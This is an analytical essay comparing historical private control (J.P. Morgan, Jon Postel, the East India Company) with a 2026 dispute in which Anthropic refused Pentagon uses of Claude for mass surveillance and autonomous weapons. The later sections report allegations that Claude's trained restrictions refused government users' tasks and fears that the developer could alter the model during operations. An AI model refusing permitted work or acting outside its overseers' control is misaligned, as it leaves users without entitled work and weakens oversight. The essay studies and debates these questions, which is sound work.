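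Morgan's refusal to help the Knickerbocker remains his most debatable decision. Coolidge Review's *Before the Fed, J.P. Morgan WAS America's Central Bank* calls it "an act of tough love" which signalled that only solvent institutions would get help. But Strong had run out of time without finding the Knickerbocker insolvent, and it reopened the following March with $2.4 million of new capital. Morgan may still have been right to save a limited fund for safer cases, but depositors who disagreed had nobody to appeal to.

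In *How J. P. Morgan Picked the Winners and Losers in the Panic*, Moen and Rodgers (2022) found from Morgan's business records that everyone who applied for emergency cash had taken part in his earlier bond syndicates, groups of firms that buy new bonds together and resell them. A lender in a hurry has good reason to deal with people he knows, but a sound firm outside Morgan's circle may have thought it pointless to ask.

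Morgan also had his own interests at stake. In November he arranged for United States Steel, a company he had put together, to buy a competitor, the Tennessee Coal, Iron and Railroad Company. A failing brokerage had pledged its shares as security for loans, so the purchase helped contain the panic. It also enlarged the biggest steel company in the country. President Theodore Roosevelt had to decide quickly whether to object, relying on the bankers' account of the danger, and he agreed not to.

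### "The first thing is character"

In 1912 a House subcommittee under Congressman Arsène Pujo investigated whether a few bankers controlled American credit. The House Committee on Banking and Currency's *Money Trust Investigation* (1912) records the committee's lawyer, Samuel Untermyer, questioning Morgan, then 75, on 19 December. Untermyer suggested that commercial credit was based primarily on money or property. "No, sir," Morgan replied, "the first thing is character." Morgan said he had once given a cheque for a million dollars to a man he knew didn't have a cent, and that someone he didn't trust could not get money from him "on all the bonds in Christendom".

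The financiers were delighted and thought Morgan had punctured the "Money Trust bubble", according to a newspaper report of the time, *Mr Pierpont Morgan and His Business Motto*. The New York Sun's *The Morgan Centenary* still celebrates the exchange as a memory of an era when character was decisive in finance.

The rest of Morgan's testimony gives less support to the argument that character makes checks unnecessary. He said that banks first asked to see a borrower's record, and that if he found a loan made through the stock exchange had gone to someone unsatisfactory, he called it in "at once, personally". He trusted his borrowers but kept the power to demand repayment, which was an external check on them.

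Morgan's own depositors were worse informed. They could withdraw their money, but the firm published no accounts to help them decide whether they should. In 1933 Senate investigators asked the firm, then under Morgan's son, what assurance a depositor had that it was solvent. Time's *Now It Is Told* reports that the answer was "Faith". Depositors could have seen a statement of the firm's condition on request, but apparently no one had ever asked.

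Untermyer also asked Morgan why he had paid about $3 million in 1910 for shares in the Equitable Life insurance company that earned him roughly an eighth of 1% a year. The shares gave him control of a company with $504 million in assets. Morgan said he had thought it was the thing to do and, when pressed, that he had no other reason. Under Bovens' definition of accountability, the committee was a forum that could ask questions and pass judgement. It had little power to impose consequences, since it concluded that, as far as it could tell, the bankers had broken no law.

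The committee found that the partners and directors of Morgan's firm and four allied banks and trust companies together held 341 directorships in 112 corporations, whose combined resources or capitalisation came to more than $22 billion. Morgan's partners alone held 72 directorships in 47 of the larger corporations. These figures overstate the group's control, because one director among many doesn't run a company. The committee agreed that no group could control the bulk of the nation's wealth, but claimed that nobody could finance an enterprise needing $10 million or more if these bankers disapproved.

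The committee did not claim to have proved abuse. Its only impartial evidence of any was possibly excessive profits, though it complained that it had not seen the banks' data. It still concluded that the concentration of power was too dangerous to tolerate, "however well founded may be the assurances of good intentions". In effect, the committee was willing to grant premise 1, that the actor is trustworthy, but rejected premise 3, that such an actor needs no outside check.

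Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who later joined the Supreme Court, turned the findings into a series of articles. In *Other People's Money*, he called interlocking directorates "the root of many evils". When the same banker sits on the boards of two companies that trade with each other, he is supposed to get the best price for both. Brandeis thought this destroyed "soundness of judgment" and that "no man can serve two masters". In one of the committee's examples, Morgan's firm, which dominated United States Steel, bought $30.5 million of bonds issued by the steel company's subsidiaries and immediately resold most of them at a profit that the steel company could perhaps have kept. Even an honest banker would face this conflict, and he might settle it in his own favour without noticing.

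Morgan died in March 1913, and Congress passed the Federal Reserve Act that December. The act created twelve regional reserve banks, which could lend to member banks, and a supervisory board in Washington that included presidential appointees. *Origins of the Federal Reserve System* (Humpage, 2023) describes this unusual structure as a compromise meant to reduce risk while easing "distrust and fears of dominance". Strong, who had examined the Knickerbocker's books for Morgan, became the first head of the New York reserve bank. In 1914 Congress also restricted interlocking directorships through the Clayton Act, which DocsTeach presents as a result of the Pujo investigation.

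Defenders of private control can fairly say that Morgan acted while the Clearing House delayed, and that replacing him didn't guarantee better results. The Federal Reserve let thousands of banks fail in the early 1930s. Moen and Rodgers (2020) warn in *How JP Morgan picked winners and losers in the Panic of 1907* that even powerful institutions may respond badly if their leaders rely on past experience. Defenders of checks can reply that after the failures of the 1930s Congress knew whom to question and could rewrite the Federal Reserve's powers, as it did in 1933 and 1935, but that it could not have reformed Morgan's judgement.

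### Postel and the root of the internet

The domain name system turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its top level, the root zone, is a short list of the servers responsible for each ending, such as .com or .uk. Whoever edits the list can create an ending or make one unreachable. In early 1998 a company called Network Solutions published the master copy under a contract with the US government, and other root servers around the world copied it.

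Jon Postel, a researcher at the University of Southern California, had the most authority over the list. The Economist wrote in 1997 that if the internet had a god, it was probably him. According to the Internet Hall of Fame, he was on the team that set up the first node of the internet's predecessor in 1969. He later edited the documents that define how the internet operates, and he ran the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which handled names and numbers. The government funded this work, so Postel was not wholly independent of it, but he held no public office.

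The people who ran the root servers followed his instructions because they trusted him. One of them said in *eDNS*, a 1997 mailing-list discussion, that he would take the root zone from "Stargate 0" if IANA told him to.

On 28 January 1998, Postel emailed eight of the twelve operators and told them to copy the list from a server at IANA instead of the one at Network Solutions, according to Domain Mondo's *The Day Jon Postel Freed Internet Root* (2015). They complied, although Tech Monitor reported at the time that five servers were redirected. Ordinary users noticed nothing, because the list itself hadn't changed. But Postel could now have changed it for much of the internet without involving Network Solutions or the government.

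Officials disagreed in public about what Postel had done. Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's adviser on internet policy, told Tech Monitor that IANA was within its rights to run such a test. *History of unannounced changes to the DNS core* (2003) quotes an Associated Press report in which Becky Burr of the Commerce Department said that the government was "very concerned" and that nobody had consulted it. A spokesman for Network Solutions said the worry was "who can authorize changes". His company had a commercial interest in the answer, but the worry was reasonable. Postel soon restored the old arrangement.

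It is still uncertain whether the redirection was a test. Simon (2002), in *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?*, published the messages Postel had sent him. Postel called it a test in his statement to the press, but not in his original instruction to the operators. Simon also had a taped interview in which Magaziner recalled that Postel had suggested the word "test" during a phone call, to save face. A colleague of Postel's insists in *DNS root redirection test* that "no bravado was involved" and that Postel didn't play games. Another participant in Simon's discussion said that Magaziner neither understood nor cared about the technical side, and that the government task force about to decide the system's future lacked basic knowledge of it.

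Brennan's competence principle, which condemns decisions by people who don't understand what they are deciding, would have favoured Postel here, because the officials who objected to his action knew much less than he did. But his knowledge did not establish whether he had the right to move the root. Simon concludes that Postel's authority "was not recognized as unequivocal", and neither side could point to a rule that both accepted.

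The government was already planning a replacement. Clinton had ordered the Commerce Department in July 1997 to privatise the naming system, and the department published its proposal two days after Postel's email. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, was formed on 30 September 1998. Postel had helped design it and expected to be its chief technical officer, but he died on 16 October, aged 55, from complications of a heart operation. RSSAC's *History of the Root Server System* (2020), the official history, has a section on the meeting and planning that followed his death.

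ICANN ran the system under agreements with the Commerce Department until 1 October 2016, when the US government gave up its role. Some American politicians feared that foreign governments would gain influence, and four states sued unsuccessfully to stop the transfer. As part of the change, ICANN adopted bylaws that let bodies representing users, businesses, engineers and governments jointly reject its budget or remove its directors. The directors cannot repeal these powers alone, so ICANN is a private actor with an external check.

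A defender of trusted private control can point out that Postel ran a critical system competently for decades, with little formal supervision and without getting rich from it. He also backed down quickly when officials objected. But the servers belonged to different organisations, and any of their operators could have refused him, so he had less control than a company has over a model that runs only on its own computers. The critic's best evidence is that none of the eight he asked refused. Their trust in Postel made him effective, but it also removed the system's only check.

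### A trading company that governed Bengal

In 1600 a royal charter gave the East India Company a monopoly of English trade with Asia. In 1765, after its army had won control of Bengal, the Company gained the right to collect the province's taxes. The British government left it in charge for reasons that had little to do with character: the Company had the soldiers and clerks, its charter gave it legal rights, and from 1767 it agreed to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year. The historian William Dalrymple adds, in an essay reprinted by DT Next as *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*, that about 40% of members of Parliament were shareholders.

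As the Company grew through its wars, it stopped describing its authority mainly as a privilege delegated by the Crown and Parliament. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022) traces this change through the records of 16,740 meetings of the Company's managers and shareholders between 1678 and 1795.

The rains failed in Bengal in 1769, and famine followed. Nobody kept a reliable count of the deaths. Dalrymple estimates that perhaps a fifth of the population died, while Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, put it at a third or more. Hastings also told the directors of the East India Company that it had collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine, because its collections had been "violently kept up to their former standard". The Company hadn't caused the drought, but it took the usual taxes from starving people, who had no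 way to remove it or even make it listen.

Parliament intervened when the Company ran out of money. In 1773 it lent the Company £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act, which put a governor-general and a council of four in charge of Bengal and set up a royal court in Calcutta. Hastings became the first governor-general, and the council soon split into factions. Pitt's India Act of 1784 went further, creating a Board of Control of ministers and other privy councillors that could direct the Company's government in India. The directors kept control of trade and most appointments.

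### Burke's trust and Hastings's trial

Between these two Acts, the politician Charles James Fox proposed to hand the Company's powers to commissioners chosen by Parliament. The Company objected that its charter gave it rights. Edmund Burke answered this objection in the House of Commons on 1 December 1783, in a passage that *In Praise of Edmund Burke's Speech on Fox's East India Bill* (2020) reprints.

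Burke argued that because people are naturally equal, any power some hold over others is artificial and must ultimately serve those subject to it. He therefore considered such power a trust in the legal sense, something held for another's benefit. He said it was "of the very essence of every trust to be rendered accountable", and that a trust should end when its holder departs substantially from its purpose.

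In Burke's view, trustees must account for their conduct because of the kind of power they hold, so the duty applies to good and bad trustees alike. For example, a guardian who manages an orphan's money honestly must still show the accounts.

But Burke didn't think the lack of accountability was enough to justify taking away the Company's power. *Mr. Burke's Speech, On the 1st December 1783* sets four conditions for overriding a charter: the matter had to be important, the abuse had to be great, it had to be habitual rather than accidental, and the company had to be incapable of curing it. Burke argued at length that the Company met all four. *Speech in Commons on India, 1783*, an extract from the same speech, describes the Company's men as "boys almost", who governed without sympathy for the people and left once they had made a fortune. Under Burke's four conditions, a firm with a clean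 record could accept his idea of a trust, submit to questioning and keep its position.

He also argued that the Company should answer to Parliament, because its power derived from Parliament. The people of Bengal, for whose benefit the Company supposedly held the trust, had no vote in Parliament. Fox's bill would have made the Company accountable without giving its subjects any control over it, so by Pettit's standard they would still have been dominated. The House of Lords rejected the bill two weeks later.

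Burke then led the prosecution of Hastings, whom the Commons impeached for corruption and for his treatment of Indian rulers and their subjects. The trial opened before the Lords in February 1788, three years after Hastings had left India, and lasted until 1795, when the Lords acquitted him of every charge. Many historians think he was more able and more interested in India than most of his colleagues, and that Burke blamed one man for the faults of a whole system. Lord Thurlow is supposed to have said that corporations have "neither bodies to be punished nor souls to be condemned". Trying Hastings gave Burke a person to accuse, but no verdict could have changed how the Company worked or helped those who had suffered.

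The new public supervisors had failings too. Private creditors, many of them British, claimed that the ruler of Arcot in southern India owed them large sums. The 1784 Act required the directors to investigate whether the debts were genuine. Burke complained in 1785 that when the directors began investigating, the Board of Control overruled them and ordered payment, benefiting creditors with friends in Parliament.

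The Company governed for another seventy years under growing supervision. After the uprising of 1857, Parliament transferred its territories to the Crown, and the Company closed in 1874. Dalrymple, who tells the story to argue for restraining technology companies, concedes that Britain's exploitation of India "continued much as before". Famines in the 1870s killed millions of people under Crown rule. The case is therefore strong evidence of what a company can do to people who have no power over it, but it does little to show that they will be better off under a state that also ignores them.

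### Why institutions took over

Abuse explains the end of the East India Company, although Parliament tolerated a great deal of it and usually acted after a financial or military crisis. Abuse doesn't explain the other two cases well. The Pujo committee admitted it couldn't prove that the bankers had abused their power, and Clinton ordered the replacement of Postel's arrangement six months before anyone could accuse Postel of hijacking the internet's root.

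| | Basis of the power | Evidence of abuse | What took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan | Wealth, connections and record in earlier crises | Conflicts of interest, but little proof of harm | Federal Reserve, 1913 |
| Postel | Technical standing and personal trust | One disputed redirection, which he reversed | ICANN, 1998 |
| East India Company | Charter, army and tax revenue | Extensive | Board of Control, 1784; the Crown, 1858 |

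Succession was an obvious danger. Morgan was 70 during the panic, and nobody could have assumed that his son would inspire the same confidence. Postel's sudden death would have caused much more trouble a year earlier. But reforms were already under way when each man died, so the deaths made change more urgent but did not cause it.

Growing scale probably did more to end these private arrangements. Moen and Rodgers (2026) suggest that rescues may have become increasingly costly for Morgan as the financial system grew more complex. Many bankers came to want a central bank for practical reasons. In *Why Didn't the United States Establish a Central Bank* (1999), Moen and Tallman argue that the panic of 1907 differed from earlier ones partly because it mainly hit trust companies, which the Clearing House didn't cover. Henry Davison, one of Morgan's partners, helped draft an early plan for a central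 bank in 1910. Postel's informal methods had suited a few thousand researchers, but by 1998 companies were fighting over trademarks and new domain endings and were ready to sue.

Legitimacy is harder to separate from these reasons. Suppose Morgan had been immortal, scrupulously honest and rich enough to stop any panic. Bankers who wanted a dependable lender would have had less need for the Federal Reserve, but Brandeis, who called the bankers' arrangements "undemocratic", would still have objected. An immortal Postel might have kept the engineers content indefinitely, but Network Solutions, foreign governments and trademark owners would still have questioned his right to decide. In both cases, the objection from legitimacy would have remained even if the person in charge had been perfect. However, people had raised it for years before anything changed, and the reforms came when influential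 people also had practical reasons to want them.

Governments left Morgan and Postel alone for a long time because they did useful work, which is partly encouraging for a company that hopes its record will protect it. But neither man's good record preserved his arrangement once the system that depended on it had grown, and AI companies want their systems to grow very quickly.

### What a chosen case can prove

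People who cite these cases mostly choose them to support a view they already hold. The Coolidge Review and The New York Sun, which admire Morgan's era, cite Morgan, while writers who want to restrain technology companies cite the East India Company. ThePrint uses the Company in a column about who will capture power from AI. *The Invisible Charter*, a paper from a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that AI companies are repeating the Company's path from trade to government, because countries come to depend on models they can't inspect, copy or refuse. In the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Raj* (2025), the political scientist Allison Stanger compares the Company with DOGE, the cost-cutting body Elon Musk led inside the American government, and Dalrymple compares it with Nvidia, Palantir and Musk's satellite network Starlink, among others. If the Company seems to resemble a chip maker, a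 satellite network and a government office equally well, the comparison is probably too loose to predict much about any of them.

The differences matter at least as much as the similarities. The Company had an army of some 200,000 men, a legal monopoly and the power to tax. AI companies have none of these, and Dalrymple acknowledges that technology companies lack armies. Most of their customers can also switch to a competitor. But some differences give AI companies more power. The Company's officials needed months to get a letter to London and back, whereas a developer can change how its model behaves for millions of users in an afternoon.

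Three cases are also too few to tell how often trusted private control goes wrong. If institutions had replaced only 37% of all such arrangements, a random sample of three would still consist entirely of replaced ones about one time in twenty (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). These three aren't a random sample either. They are famous partly because they ended in a panic, a public quarrel or a conquest, while arrangements that worked quietly left less for historians to write about.

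A single case can still refute a sweeping claim. Postel's long record shows that unsupervised private control does not always lead to serious abuse, and the Pujo investigation shows that people can have reason to want checks on an actor even when they do not doubt its honesty. A case can also reveal a mechanism to look for elsewhere, such as Morgan's reliance on people he already knew or the Company's shareholders in Parliament. Only evidence about a particular AI company can show whether the same mechanism operates there.

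Cases that nobody has used to make a point are also useful. Much of the internet runs on Linux, an operating system that Linus Torvalds began in 1991, and he still has the final say over what goes into its core. No public institution has replaced him. But Linux is free software, so anyone who dislikes his decisions can copy the code and develop it without him. The Knickerbocker's depositors, the users of the root zone and the farmers of Bengal had no comparable way to leave.

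## Should a company be able to refuse an elected government the use of its technology?

Ukraine's army also came to depend on Starlink, a satellite network run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX that provides internet access almost anywhere. SpaceX switched the service on in Ukraine within hours of a minister's public request in February 2022. Soldiers were soon using it to communicate, fly drones and direct artillery, and no other supplier could have replaced it quickly.

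That September, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones lost their Starlink connection near the coast and washed ashore. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally said that Musk had secretly told his engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of Crimea. Isaacson withdrew this as the book came out. In his corrected account, coverage near Crimea was already off, the Ukrainians didn't know, and Musk refused an urgent request to turn it on because he feared the attack would start a major war. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in an act of war. He later added that American sanctions had ruled out coverage in Crimea, and that he would have provided it if the American president had ordered him to.

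The correction matters because declining to extend a service is less drastic than cutting it off during an operation. But the correction relies largely on what Musk told Isaacson, and even if it is right, the Ukrainians planned an attack without knowing where the system would stop working.

Reuters reported a more serious case in July 2025. Three people familiar with the order told the agency that in late September 2022 Musk had instructed a senior engineer to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine, including Kherson, while Ukrainian troops were advancing there. At least a hundred terminals lost service. According to a Ukrainian military official, an attempt to encircle Russian troops at the town of Beryslav stalled, although Ukraine later retook it. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but didn't say what was wrong with it. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because nobody has made the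 company produce its records.

In June 2023 the Pentagon announced a contract with SpaceX for Starlink services in Ukraine. The New York Times reported the following month that the deal covered 400 to 500 new terminals and let the Pentagon decide where in Ukraine they would work. This gave Washington, rather than Kyiv, a check on SpaceX's control over a small part of the network. In March 2025, while pressing Ukraine to negotiate with Russia, the American government suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images it had been supplying through the company Maxar. Ukrainians who worried about depending on Musk's judgement therefore also had reason to worry about depending on an allied government's.

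### Anthropic's two exceptions

Unlike Musk, who refused a foreign government but said he would have obeyed his own, Anthropic refused its own government. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026) sets out the history of that dispute, most of which neither side contests.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers and could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But the terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human making the decision.

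In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a new contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei explained why in a statement reprinted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, by the technology analyst Ben Thompson. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, even where it was legal. He thought autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's models were too unreliable to control them.

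A manufacturer usually knows better than its customers what its product can't safely do, so Anthropic had good standing to say that Claude wasn't ready to control weapons. But it had no comparable expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should permit. Its refusal to help with surveillance was more like a printer's refusal to print a pamphlet he finds repugnant, which is a matter of conscience and requires no special knowledge.

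Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that the company was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it.

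Anthropic did not give way. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and announced that no military contractor could do business with it. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that evening. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, yet the next morning his under secretary, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new draft terms and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

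### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Judge Lin, in California, ruled for the company on almost every claim. The law before her defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. She held that this covers covert acts, not open insistence on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with the company.

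After Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban, Michael set out the government's whole rationale in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what anyone asks it. The Pentagon and its contractors also test each new model first. The government then relied on the claim that it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models". Lin thought the law required more than distrust of a supplier that had been open about its position.

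On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law at issue covers "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned in the majority opinion that "manipulate" doesn't imply a bad motive, and that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The company's good faith was therefore irrelevant.

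Katsas pointed out that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A disagreement over whether the contract covered an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure what Claude would do. MeriTalk quotes his conclusion that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training".

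These facts are weaker evidence than they sound. The refusals that Lin's ruling describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public-health agency that was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The operation was apparently the American raid that seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to a Semafor report quoted by Stratechery, an executive at Palantir, a military software company, inferred from a conversation with an Anthropic official that Anthropic disapproved of the raid, and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied objecting, and Amodei told the Pentagon so before the ban. Still, a commander could reasonably want more certainty than this. Even a Lawfare article arguing that the designation was unlawful accepted that Claude raised "some concerning vendor reliability issues" for the government.

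The majority also rejected Anthropic's other arguments. It held that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety, and that a chance to respond afterwards was enough when the government needed to move quickly.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", so the law covers only hostile or deceptive acts. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree "to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Lawyers who advise contractors have similar worries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud provider would count as a risk if it said it would cut off a government that didn't pay its bills.

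Both rulings remain in force. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while a permanent injunction blocks the other designation (National Law Review). Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the court would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

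Neither court held that Anthropic had to let the military use Claude for anything. The courts disagreed about what a government may do to a company that refuses, which is a narrower question than whether the company should have refused.

### Who should decide how an army uses its tools?

In a post quoted by Stratechery, Palmer Luckey argues against Anthropic by asking whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Luckey founded Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, so he has a commercial interest in the military's freedom to buy them, but his argument still deserves an answer. He thinks apparently simple restrictions leave a lot to discretion. If a contract allows autonomous weapons only for defence, someone has to decide whether protecting an asset during an attack counts as defence, or whether a carrier group off a hostile country's coast does. If the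 company decides, its executives are making military policy, and voters can't remove them.

Amodei answered that his exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. But Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception. If Michael's account is accurate, the offer was probably meant to be helpful, but it is Luckey's best evidence, because an officer who has to telephone a company during a crisis is asking it to make an operational decision. The Pentagon would have liked a flat ban less, but it would have left Anthropic with less discretion.

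Luckey also gives too little weight to the difference between a supplier's terms and a law. Anthropic's terms applied only to Claude. They didn't forbid the military from building autonomous weapons, and Anduril could keep selling them. An elected government that dislikes one company's terms can buy from another, as this government did the same evening.

Thompson agrees with Luckey but makes a harsher argument. He thinks international law means little because nobody can enforce it against a powerful state, and that something similar is true of a company's terms of service. Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson reasons that if AI is that powerful, a company that controls it has power that could rival the American military's, and no government would tolerate that. He concludes that if Anthropic doesn't accept a subordinate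 position, the government will destroy it or remove Amodei.

Thompson's argument is mainly a prediction that "the ones with guns aren't going to tolerate it", which would be just as plausible if the government were a dictatorship. Armed people may be certain to stop something without being right to do so. Thompson also makes the moral claim that an elected president and Congress should hold such power rather than an executive in San Francisco. That claim depends on the value of elections, so it needs Luckey's argument and gets no support from the prediction about force.

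Thompson's warning has been only moderately accurate as a prediction so far. The government tried to cut Anthropic off from government contractors, which would have included the cloud companies Anthropic runs on. But by April officials were discussing with Amodei how to use the company's new model, Mythos, and according to the National Law Review summary, the D.C. Circuit cited reports valuing the company at more than $900 billion. Thompson could fairly answer that he was talking about future AI, since he said current models obviously don't rival the military. His warning is useful to anyone who hopes principled companies will hold back a determined government, because such a government has many ways to retaliate.

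### If a company had built the bomb

*AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026) develops the nuclear comparison into a thought experiment. Erik Torenberg works at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in Anduril and other technology companies and so has a financial interest in military demand for their products. He imagines President Truman in mid-1945, preparing to invade Japan with casualty projections in the millions. The head of a private company called McBombalds telephones to say it has built two atomic bombs. The company will let Truman demonstrate one in an uninhabited place but not use it on a city, and it has fitted a switch that disarms the bomb near any population centre. McBombalds keeps its own arsenal, on which it can override the switch, and its executives assure Truman that they can be trusted.

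Torenberg admits that it isn't obvious what Truman should do, and that the American government won't always be the best steward of a new invention. But he thinks critics of the Pentagon must explain why someone else deserves the power more, and writes that "America is all we have" until they do.

The story is a strong objection to the argument from trustworthiness. Hardly anyone would let McBombalds keep its bombs just because its executives were decent people, however good the evidence of their decency. The story is a weaker objection to Anthropic's refusal, because much of its force comes from McBombalds having a private arsenal that could destroy a city when Truman could not. Anthropic wasn't proposing to carry out mass surveillance itself while denying it to the government. Someone who refuses to help with such surveillance may believe that nobody should have the power to do it.

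The comparison also assumes that the company is the only supplier. Truman could not have bought a bomb elsewhere in 1945, whereas the Pentagon had several AI companies to choose from. *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had also deployed dozens of open-weight models, which anyone can run without the developer's help. It adds that users prefer the best models to the tenth best only about six times out of ten. That figure dates from March, and an advantage in one kind of task, such as finding weaknesses in software, can matter more to an army than how users rank models overall.

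If the comparison did hold, it would support a broader conclusion than Torenberg needs. Governments don't let companies own nuclear weapons on any terms. Even if McBombalds sold Truman his bombs without conditions, a fast-food chain would still have an atomic arsenal, and the danger would be nearly as great. So if frontier models are like bombs, OpenAI's willingness to sign the Pentagon's contract should reassure nobody. The remedy would be public control of every developer, because punishing only the one that attached conditions would leave most of the problem in place.

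However, Anthropic can't entirely dismiss the comparison, because it has spent years warning people how dangerous this technology could become. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank used those statements against the company in the appeal. A company that expects its product to transform the balance of power between countries has a weak claim to be left alone like an ordinary software business.

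### Why a refusal may still be justified

Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", even though the America First Policy Institute, for which he writes, sided with the government and thought Lin's ruling was wrong. He objects to a supplier of critical AI reserving control over lawful military uses. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so the two sides were closer on this point than their public statements suggested.

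A company's right to refuse has limits. In an emergency, a state may need something that only one company makes, and the Defense Production Act exists partly for that reason. Congress wrote that law, and a company can challenge the government's use of it in court. But if the government blacklists a company until it agrees, it gets the same result without having to show that it needs the product.

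Amodei's stronger argument is that a use of AI may be lawful only because Congress has not yet considered it. American law lets the government buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he argued that it does so because nobody could previously combine such records into a detailed picture of everyone's life. AI makes that possible. Thompson shares the worry, and says that many protections people thought they had from the law really came from the effort surveillance used to require. But he concludes that Congress should pass new laws, and that cheering on an unelected executive who makes these decisions is a step towards despotism.

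They disagree about what should happen until Congress acts. If Anthropic refuses, its executives have decided that existing law is inadequate, which is normally a legislature's job. If it agrees, surveillance may become routine before any legislator votes on it, and agencies rarely give up a tool they rely on. Refusal is easier to undo. Congress could authorise the surveillance next year and the Pentagon could find a willing supplier, but people whose private lives are already in a government database can't get their privacy back.

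The executive also decides, at least at first, what the law allows. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls for years. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the programme went beyond what Congress had authorised, but only after Edward Snowden had made it public. A contract for "all lawful uses" would in practice have covered the programme for as long as it stayed secret, and voters can't punish a government for surveillance they don't know about.

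Hegseth complained about "unelected tech executives". He is also unelected, but he answers to more people than Amodei does, since the president can dismiss him, Congress can question him and the courts can overrule him. He announced the designation on social media before his department had done the paperwork, and his letters to Congress left out the discussion of milder measures that one of the laws required. Judge Lin held him to that law. Her court demanded reasons, judged them and struck down his decision, which meets every part of the definition of accountability. The other court gave him much more latitude. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that when that court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed the financial harm to "a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military technology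 during a war. Courts often defer most to governments in wartime, when governments may be most tempted to overreach.

### Whom to trust, the company or the state?

Each side wanted the other to rely on its good faith. In one email Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its principle of lawful use. The government later told the court that it couldn't trust Anthropic not to secretly tamper with its models. Each side's distrust was reasonable up to a point, since the Pentagon had a history of secret surveillance and Anthropic does train its views about acceptable conduct into Claude.

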